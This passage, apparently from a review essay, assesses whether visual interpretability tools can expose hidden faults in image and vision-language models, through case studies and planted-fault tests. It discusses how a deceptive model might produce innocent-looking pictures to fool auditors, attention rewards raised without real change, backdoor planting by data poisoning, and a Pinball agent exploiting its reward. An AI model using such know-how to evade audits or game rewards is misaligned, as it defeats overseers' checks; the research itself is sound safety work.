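The maps did improve. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the larger of the two models, the share inside the box rose from 19.3 to 30.1 per cent. A comparison model trained without the map reward reached 25.3 per cent, so the reward accounts for a little under half of the gain. Accuracy on questions about charts rose from 84.0 to 88.2 per cent, and the average over nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher than the comparison model's. Training on the map reward alone, without any reward for correct answers, lowered that average by only 0.6 points.

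The gain in accuracy may depend on the model. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) repeated the method with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and a wider set of 25 benchmarks. The model averaged 63.6 when trained with a map reward and 63.5 when trained without one.

Even if the training works, the map becomes weaker evidence. In the experiment with coloured squares and handwritten digits, a hit in the expected region was about 15 times as likely from the sound classifier as from the faulty one. If training on maps raised the hit rates to 95 per cent for the sound classifier and 50 per cent for the faulty one, that ratio would fall below two. The training might also make faulty models rarer, as intended, so a developer could end up with a better model whose map is less informative.

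A reward based on a model's attention can also rise when that attention barely changes. Berger and colleagues designed a reward that is higher when two chosen attention heads attend to the objects mentioned in each step of the model's reasoning. A separate program locates those objects. After training, responses were about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. The team then gave the same 200 texts to the models from before and after training. The two heads put the same share of attention on the mentioned regions in both models (0.462), while the average over all heads in that layer rose slightly, from 0.612 to 0.621. The reward had gone up mainly because the model now wrote text that fitted its existing attention. An auditor who saw only the better match between text and attention would probably have concluded that the attention had improved.

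Other rewards are cruder. *Reward Design* (a possible short form of the title) uses the share of attention on pixels that aren't white as its target.

A model can score well under the scheme in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) by attending to any object, relevant or not.

Gong and colleagues checked that their maps were faithful by deleting the pixels the maps marked as most important, and the maps compared well with those of six other methods. But they ran this check before training the model on the maps. To test the trained model, they added noise to either the boxed region or the background. Noise in the box hurt the trained model more than the original, which suggests that the trained model relies more on that region. They also report that noise in the background hurt it less, but their figures don't support this, since the trained model lost at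 least as many percentage points as the original under every kind of noise.

The map also leaves out indirect routes. Osaka and colleagues found that image information can reach an answer through the question tokens, and a reward for direct contributions does not constrain that route. An auditor would do better to judge a model trained with this reward by a test that was not used in training, such as covering the background and running the model again.

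### Access, choice of method and the deceptive model

Manipulating a picture usually requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. That is reassuring when a company audits its own model and nobody on staff has a motive to tamper with it, but not when a regulator receives the model from the company it is examining.

Restricting access to the weights does not rule out deception by the model itself. The model consists of its weights but can't rewrite them at will, so any tendency to produce misleading pictures would have to arise in training. This seems most likely if developers train on the pictures or keep discarding models whose pictures look bad, and restricting access prevents neither practice.

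Such a disguise would also be difficult, because the computation behind the hidden goal would have to keep working while producing innocent-looking pictures in a tool that the model may never have encountered. Researchers have trained language models not to reveal a behaviour when questioned, but a model can do that without disguising its activations.

Auditors can also choose their methods and settings after the developer has handed over the model. Geirhos and colleagues instead assume a fixed tool that the developer knows in advance. They think it is easy to build a detector for any one manipulation once people know about it, but the range of possible manipulations is vast, and they expect a long contest between attack and defence. Small changes of settings didn't defeat their own manipulations. One still worked when the search started from a photograph instead of noise, and the other still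 worked without the usual random shifts and rotations. A different kind of test is more promising, such as removing a unit and watching what the model does, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw direction.

The auditor's freedom to choose what to inspect should remain fairly useful against a deceptive model, provided that nobody used the chosen tool in training. The auditor can compute a gradient map or read a unit's weights without asking the model anything, and the model has no obvious way to predict which unit or derivative the auditor will pick. This freedom helps less when the auditor follows up with a behavioural test, because the model may recognize the test.

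Feature visualization may have a similar weakness. Its synthesized images look very different from those a model processes in use, and the experiment on Inception-V1 suggests that even a network that isn't deceptive processes them differently from photographs. Changing the search settings doesn't remove the limit on what the strongest response can reveal, whether or not the model is deceptive.

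## Faults that visual tools have found in practice

The fourth premise is that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for will still find the fault. If so, some people who have used visual tools should have found faults that surprised them.

To judge a case, one has to establish who knew what about the fault before anyone used the tool. A fault is planted if researchers put it into the model on purpose. It is suspected if somebody already had a reason to expect it, such as a poor test result or a flaw in the training data, and unsuspected if nobody did. Some cases are mixed, because a team can expect a model to rely on something in the background without knowing what.

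### A wolf detector that looked for snow

In perhaps the most famous example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), the researchers planted the fault. The paper introduced LIME, a black-box tool that hides parts of an input in many combinations, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Then 27 graduate students saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before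 seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

The explanations evidently helped, but part of the gain may come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no comparison group did that without the explanations. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations, because both mistakes suggested it.

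The same paper also describes a fault that nobody planted. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues already knew that it relied on things like message headers and authors' names. They showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning the words that most influenced the classifier and asked which to delete. Three rounds of deleting and retraining took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time and produced classifiers that did much better on the websites. In an earlier study by other researchers, people had looked at many of the mistakes on this dataset without noticing the problem.

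### The horse and the source tag

Researchers often call a model that relies on such cues a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans actually relied on subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

The best-known Clever Hans example in machine learning is a horse classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary.

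Their tool was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. If input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to the total entering unit $j$, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then in the basic version

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If a unit with relevance 8 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 back to the second. The shares of all pixels add up to the output score.

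To measure how much each system relied on an object's surroundings, the team divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. On horses the two systems were about equally accurate, with average precision of 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 per cent for the network. The network's heatmap marked the horse, but almost all the relevance in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was in the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. Averaging over many horse photographs showed relevance concentrated in the same corner.

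A follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

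The tag is a fairly good example of an unsuspected cue. The 2015 team was looking for reliance on context and listed flaws in the data among the things it hoped to detect, so it suspected this general kind of fault. But the tag had gone unnoticed in a public dataset from 2007, and ordinary test scores couldn't expose it because the test photographs had tags too.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

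Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person who samples only a few may miss the unusual ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used software to sort the heatmaps first, a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

1. Draw an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others.
3. Find groups of similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
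4. Have a person look at each group and judge whether it reflects a legitimate way of recognizing the class.

In its simplest form, spectral clustering starts from a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of heatmaps $i$ and $j$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of $W$, and let $L = D - W$. If we assign a number $v_i$ to every heatmap, then

$$v^T L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2,$$

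which is small only if similar heatmaps get similar numbers. When the heatmaps form $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, each group can have its own number at no cost, and exactly $k$ eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger. This jump, the eigengap, suggests how many groups there are. For example, take four heatmaps in two pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups.

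The method found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One marked the horse and rider, and one marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two marked the source tag, one in portrait-format photographs and one in landscape-format photographs. Clustering therefore recovered the tag without anyone pointing to it, but the team had known about the tag for years.

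Clustering revealed a new fault in the other system, the neural network that had looked sound on horses. Its heatmaps for "aeroplane" split into clearly separate groups, and the heatmaps in one group marked the borders of the image. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The team had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the fault.

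The tool found this fault before anyone suspected it, and an experiment confirmed it. The method probably worked so well because padding is always in the same place. A cue that moves around the picture, or one that lies inside the object like the red of the apples, might not produce its own group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also drew heatmaps for a network that plays the Atari game Pinball better than people do. After long training, the heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. The team looked at the games and saw the agent move the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudge the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would trigger the tilt mechanism. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an alignment fault, because the agent earned its score in a way that the game's designers presumably didn't intend, though anyone watching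 it play could have seen this without a heatmap.

### Baseballs and sharks

An activation atlas combines feature visualization with a large sample of real images. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesized an image for each average. The result is a map of the layer, with animal heads in one region and lettering in another.

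The team also used atlases to compare two classes. They estimated how much an activation vector $h$ supports class $c$ as

$$s_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h\, \mathrm{logit}_c,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}_c$ is the raw score of the class, and arranged the synthesized images by the difference between the two values of $s_c$. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the images on the diver's side included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark's side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

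Carter and colleagues tested this by pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They also tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the team could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to make sure it wasn't just covering up the evidence for the right answer.

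They write that the technique revealed these patches "before we knew to look for them". Others had already shown that a small patch can fool a classifier, but nobody had a reason to connect baseballs with sharks, so this fault also counts as unsuspected. The success is modest, because some comparisons suggested no patches, some of the synthesized images led to patches that didn't work, and the team tested only one network. Patches designed by an automatic search are also far more effective.

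The atlas would also be hard to use for the kind of second chance Olah described. Carter and colleagues say that atlases of two slightly different models can't usefully be compared, so developers who retrained the network to remove the baseball problem could not easily check the result that way. The atlas also covers only activations that occur in the sample, so it would miss a fault that appears on a rare input unless the sample included that input.

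### Written words in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. The first they found responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Goh and Michael Petrov discovered it by looking at the real images that activated it most, not through feature visualization. The team used synthesized images, real images and pictures of English words for their wider survey. They judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 units interpretable.

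When a unit responds both to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else can fool the model. When the team wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent. OpenAI describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank.

It is less clear that the tools deserve the credit. According to Fortune (2021), the researchers said their methods had uncovered the weakness. But according to the list of contributions in the article by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed studying attacks with written words, and Chelsea Voss confirmed by experiment that they worked. The list doesn't describe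 how Radford made his observation. The fault was therefore at least partly suspected before anyone tested it, although examining the units helps researchers explain why the attacks work and choose which words to try.

The units also pointed to possible faults that nobody needs to have suspected beforehand. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes one unit that links Islam with terrorism and another that links Mexico with immigration, and calls units on sensitive topics a warning sign of possible bias. CLIP might, for instance, treat parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background. This is the kind of lead described in the fourth premise, since few people would think to test for it, but the team raised it only as a possibility.

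### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted these results because the training X-rays of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label. To reproduce the problem, they combined 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital.

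A network trained on these images did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data, which they had expected to be safer because it all came from one region. These networks also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Even this unexpected result came from a behavioural test. The team looked for the particular shortcuts only after performance dropped, and an account in Physics World gives the same order of events.

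They drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x;\, x')\big].$$

Here $D$ is a collection of baseline images, the negative X-rays from the training data. Using a collection avoids having to pick one arbitrary baseline. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that show which side of the body is which. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks altered the lungs, but they often added or removed these letters too.

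To confirm the finding, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Although the test used only one pair of images, it leaves little doubt that the network used the letters.

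Researchers already suspected the fault, and the letters were no great surprise, because they knew of the pneumonia network that relied on a metal token. The maps were still useful, because a test on outside data can't expose shortcuts that also work in new hospitals. Patient positioning, for example, differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both datasets. From this and the drop in performance, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, less than the outside test alone would have suggested.

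It is hard to say how much harm the discovery prevented. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. Janizek added that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and its problems become clear only across many images.

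The team recommended collecting positive and negative X-rays in the same way, and training networks to grade the visible signs of disease. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux tried to remove the shortcuts by isolating the lungs in each image before classifying them. Their heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists consider important, but their experiments still showed bias from the dataset.

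### How far the record can be trusted

It is roughly true that visual tools have rarely caught a problem nobody suspected, but the aeroplane padding is a clear exception. The horse tag and the baseball patch are also good exceptions, although the researchers were already looking for faults of that general kind.

These cases date from 2015 to 2021. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of vision-language models described earlier found an unsuspected fault. *Seeing but Not Believing* comes closest, but the wrong answers in that study are visible without a map.

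Developers also can't use a list of successes to estimate how often an audit would catch a fault. Researchers publish heatmaps that expose a source tag but seldom report those that show nothing, so the same handful of discoveries could have come from twenty inspections or twenty thousand. Even a complete count of inspections that found nothing would include both sound models and models whose faults the tools missed. The aeroplane case is unusual because the team reported its own failed inspection and later learned that it had missed a fault.

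So far, visual tools have mostly helped with faults that somebody already suspected. For example, when a hospital knows that a dataset is confounded, a map can help it decide whether to mask the letters or reposition the patients. But the findings usually led only to a publication or a recommendation. The exception is the religion classifier, where people used the explanations to produce a better model.

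Apart from the religion classifier's words and the Pinball agent's trick, every fault here is a cue in an image. People can see that such a cue is irrelevant as soon as a map highlights it, because they already know, for example, that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. None of the faults is a concealed goal. There is no sign that any of these models had such a goal, so these cases aren't evidence that the tools would miss one, but they also don't directly support using the tools to look for one.

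| Fault | What prompted the inspection | Tool | Suspected beforehand? | Confirmation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | A test of the tool | LIME | Planted | Known by design | Students' trust in the classifier fell |
| Headers and names in religion posts | Known flaws in the data | LIME | Yes | Poor results on new websites | Crowd workers improved the classifier |
| Source tag on horses | A study of context | LRP heatmaps | The kind of fault, but not the tag | Removing the tag and pasting it on a car | Advice to check data and models with heatmaps |
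| Padding around aeroplanes | A survey of all classes | Clustered LRP heatmaps | No | Changing the padding | Clustering proposed as a wider check |
| Nudging in Pinball | A study of game strategies | LRP heatmaps | Apparently not | Looking at the games | A warning that the trick might stop working |
| Baseball taken for a shark | Exploration of the network | Activation atlas | No, though patch attacks were known | Pasting patches into 1,000 photographs per pair | A public notebook for finding more patches |
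| Written words in CLIP | Exploration, and the observation that CLIP could read | Real images, feature visualization and pictures of words | Partly | Writing words on images | OpenAI published the attacks |
| Letters and positioning in X-rays | Confounded data and poor results elsewhere | Expected Gradients and generative networks | Yes | Swapping letters and moving shoulders | Advice on data collection, though later work still found bias |

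## Tests with deliberately planted faults

Researchers can measure how often a visual tool misses faults by planting some in a model, as in the auditing game, and counting how many the tool catches. Three teams published such tests on image classifiers in 2022 and 2023. They used different faults and tasks, and their results only partly agree.

### Whether a faulty model's pictures look unusual

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) set a minimal requirement that a faulty model's pictures should at least differ from those of normal models. For comparison, they trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. They then collected 24 anomalous ResNet-50s from seven families.

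Three families are stark, meaning that the anomaly usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test photographs, so a developer would notice it without any pictures. These ten models had learned from images with random noise, from stylized images that make texture unreliable, or from images altered slightly to fool the network (adversarial training). The other 14 models have subtler anomalies:

- Six have a backdoor. A small trigger pattern makes them misclassify almost any image, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by at most one percentage point.
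- Four rely to some degree on a spurious cue, because the class number appeared in the corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of their training images.
- Three never saw one of the 1,000 classes, such as backpacks, and get every image of it wrong.
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces, which hardly affects its overall accuracy but makes it much worse at recognizing harmonicas.

They tested four saliency methods and one kind of feature visualization, the caricature, which exaggerates what one layer detects in a photograph $x$. The caricature is the synthesized image $x'$ that maximizes $f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$, where $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$.

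To measure how unusual a picture is, Denain and Steinhardt compared it with the pictures that the $n = 12$ normal models produce for the same photograph. Let $z$ be the suspect model's picture, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those of the normal models, and $d$ a distance that agrees fairly well with people's judgements of visual similarity. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

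The denominator is the average distance between two normal models, so it measures how much the pictures vary when only the random seed changes. Suppose the pictures from three normal models are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 apart, and the suspect's picture is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 away from them. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is 2. A score near 1 would mean that the suspect differs from normal models about as much as they differ from each other.

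The team averaged this score over 50 random test photographs and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than each of the 12 normal models' averages. A thirteenth normal model, judged the same way, would be counted as detected by chance about once in 13 tries. The table shows how many models each tool detected.

| Anomaly (number of models) | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
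|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stylized images (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number in the corner (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every tool caught all the stark anomalies, except for three tools that missed the mildest case of adversarial training. No tool caught more than seven of the 14 subtle anomalies. An auditor who used both caricatures and Integrated Gradients would have caught ten, but would have had no basis in the earlier literature for choosing that pair.

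The missing classes were hard to detect partly because a random sample of 50 photographs has only about a 5 per cent chance of including a backpack. Denain and Steinhardt also suggest that classes share most of their features, so a network trained without backpacks learns nearly the same features as one trained with them. More surprisingly, caricatures picked out all six backdoored models even though the 50 photographs contained no triggers, so the backdoors must have changed how the networks process ordinary images. Half of these backdoors were planted by poisoning between 30 and 50 per cent of the training data, far more than an attacker would need.

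The results also depend on the choice of distance. When the team computed $d$ with two other networks, Guided Backpropagation detected one of the six backdoored models with one network and five with the other, instead of four. It also detected one of the three models with a missing class. Caricatures from one layer even detected the model trained on blurred faces, but with so many combinations of tool, layer and distance, a few detections are likely to be luck.

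### Whether a picture shows which inputs are affected

In a second test, the auditor no longer has to find an affected image. The team took 40 normal photographs and 40 on which the model behaves abnormally, for instance because they contain a backdoor trigger. They calculated the probability that an abnormal photograph gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

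| Anomaly | Four saliency methods | Caricatures, seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Class number in the corner | 0.42 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Missing class | 0.40 to 0.81 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Blurred faces | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.82 |

Fifty-four per cent of the scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that chance would produce with this many photographs. Caricatures count heavily in this figure because each of the seven layers is scored separately. Only about a quarter of the saliency scores fell in that range, compared with about two thirds of the caricature scores.

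Caricatures reveal that all six backdoored models are unusual, but mostly don't show which images set off the backdoor. Integrated Gradients detects only one of the six on ordinary photographs. It separates images with a trigger from images without one almost perfectly, but an auditor can use this only if they have the trigger.

Oddly, Integrated Gradients did worst (0.42) on the model trained with a class number on every image. This may be because a photograph without a number is also unusual for this model, so its maps may look strange in both groups.

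Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treat a failure as strong evidence against a tool and a success as weak evidence for it. In practice, normal models differ in much more than their random seed, which would make an anomaly harder to notice. The developer of a large new model usually has no set of normal models to compare it with. The new model differs from all older ones in many harmless ways, and a high anomaly score would not show which differences matter.

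### A hospital tag that nobody mentions

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from a more practical situation. A hospital is about to use a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer who receives the network doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. Can she find this out from the explanations?

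The team trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of hands, grading arthritis in knees, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a text tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background. To check that a network had really come to rely on the signal, they defined a spurious score. For a signal $c$ that goes with class $j$,

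$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\big[f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big],$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal and $f(x)$ is the class that the network chooses. Suppose that a network assigns 1,000 X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and that pasting in the tag changes 900 of these answers to "pre-puberty". The score is then 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all classes and all three signals. Networks in between, with a moderate reliance on the cue, played no part in the test.

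Three measures then compare saliency maps. Each uses SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images.

| Measure | What it compares | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD) | The spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The map can confirm a fault that the user already suspects |
| Cause for Concern (CCM) | The maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the signal | The user gets no warning |
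| False Alarm (FAM) | The maps of a normal and a spurious network for an image with the signal | A normal network can look faulty |

For the tag, the scores across the three tasks were as follows. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image.

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 to 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
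| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.68 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.73 |

The maps marked the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. With the blurred background, K-SSD was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps couldn't confirm that fault even for someone who suspected it. The maps also produced false alarms. When a normal network received a tagged image, its map resembled the ideal map for a faulty network, with a similarity of at least 0.41 for every method and task. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound network.

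Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM scores that saliency maps give no warning of an unknown cue. This is plausible for Guided Backpropagation. But by the paper's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, and the other three methods score in or just above that range. Taken literally, these scores mean that the spurious and normal networks produced rather different maps, which could have been a warning.

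The scores don't show whether an engineer would notice the spurious network, because the paper doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal networks are. If that similarity were 0.8, the spurious network would stand out clearly, but if it were also about 0.37, the engineer would have nothing to notice. The anomaly score includes this comparison in its denominator, and using that score, Integrated Gradients detected all four networks that had learned from numbered images.

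Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticize the measures more directly. They made artificial heatmaps for a toy task in which one network relies on a stripe. An ideal method, which marks the stripe for the faulty network and the shape for the normal one, scored a CCM of 0.991. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished an ideal method from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had reported an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. SSIM depends on how the software scales the images. This may explain the gap, but it also makes any fixed boundary between weak and strong similarity doubtful.

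Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a network is faulty. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. From one heatmap, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for the square, 83 per cent for the stripe and 72 per cent for the noise, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was higher, at 84 to 90 per cent, on images of the affected class that didn't contain the artefact, which are the images on which an unsuspecting engineer would need a warning.

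The maps can contain traces of a cue that isn't in the image, and Cardozo and colleagues believe people often can't see them. But their classifier was trained on 140 networks with known labels and the same artefact. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can't assemble such a collection, and a classifier trained on stripes may not recognize the traces of a hospital tag.

### What users made of the explanations

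That leaves the user study as the main evidence for the claim that saliency maps give no warning. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group had been told about possible spurious signals, and the other, blinded group had not.

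Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names and illustrates with example images. Others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and participants in a control condition saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
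|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants given TCAV rejected the spurious model (median 2). No blinded group rejected it, which supports the paper's conclusion that these explanations don't reliably help people find a fault they aren't expecting.

The blinded ratings did differ slightly between models with SmoothGrad. The median fell from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the spurious one, while without explanations it stayed at 4. The paper marks the blinded SmoothGrad result for the spurious model as statistically significant, so the maps may have made some people hesitate. But a one-point difference in medians is weak evidence, because informed participants without any explanation rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one. Being told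 about possible signals didn't help SmoothGrad users at all. This counts against saliency maps more than the blinded result does, because they had seemed best at confirming a suspicion.

SmoothGrad was also the only saliency method in the user study. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the claim that users get no warning depends on CCM scores without a baseline and on the assumption that users would do no better with these methods than with SmoothGrad. That assumption is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

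The concept method also requires someone to think of the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag as a segment in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Based on these results, they advise practitioners who want to confirm a suspected cue with a saliency map to choose images that contain the cue and draw the map for the class that the cue predicts.

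### Twelve triggers and a thousand readers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in one ResNet-50. They chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognize, of three types:

- *Patches*: a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog".
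- *Styles*: a texture applied to the whole image. The look of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream".
- *Natural features*: an object that is really in the photograph. A fork makes it answer "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph. The other half worked only on photographs of one class, such as a strawberry that makes the network label a red wolf as a goose. To plant a patch or style, the team altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. To plant a natural feature, they relabelled about one in 1,500 without altering them, choosing images that already contained the object. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

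They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have. For 100 images, they computed the correlation between each method's saliency map and the true position of the patch, using the ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. They used an edge detector as the baseline, and only occlusion beat it consistently. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

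The correlation is highest when a map covers the whole patch evenly. A map with one bright spot in the middle of a smiley face would therefore score poorly, even though that spot might be enough to make a person look there. Still, most of these maps marked the patch no more precisely than the edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

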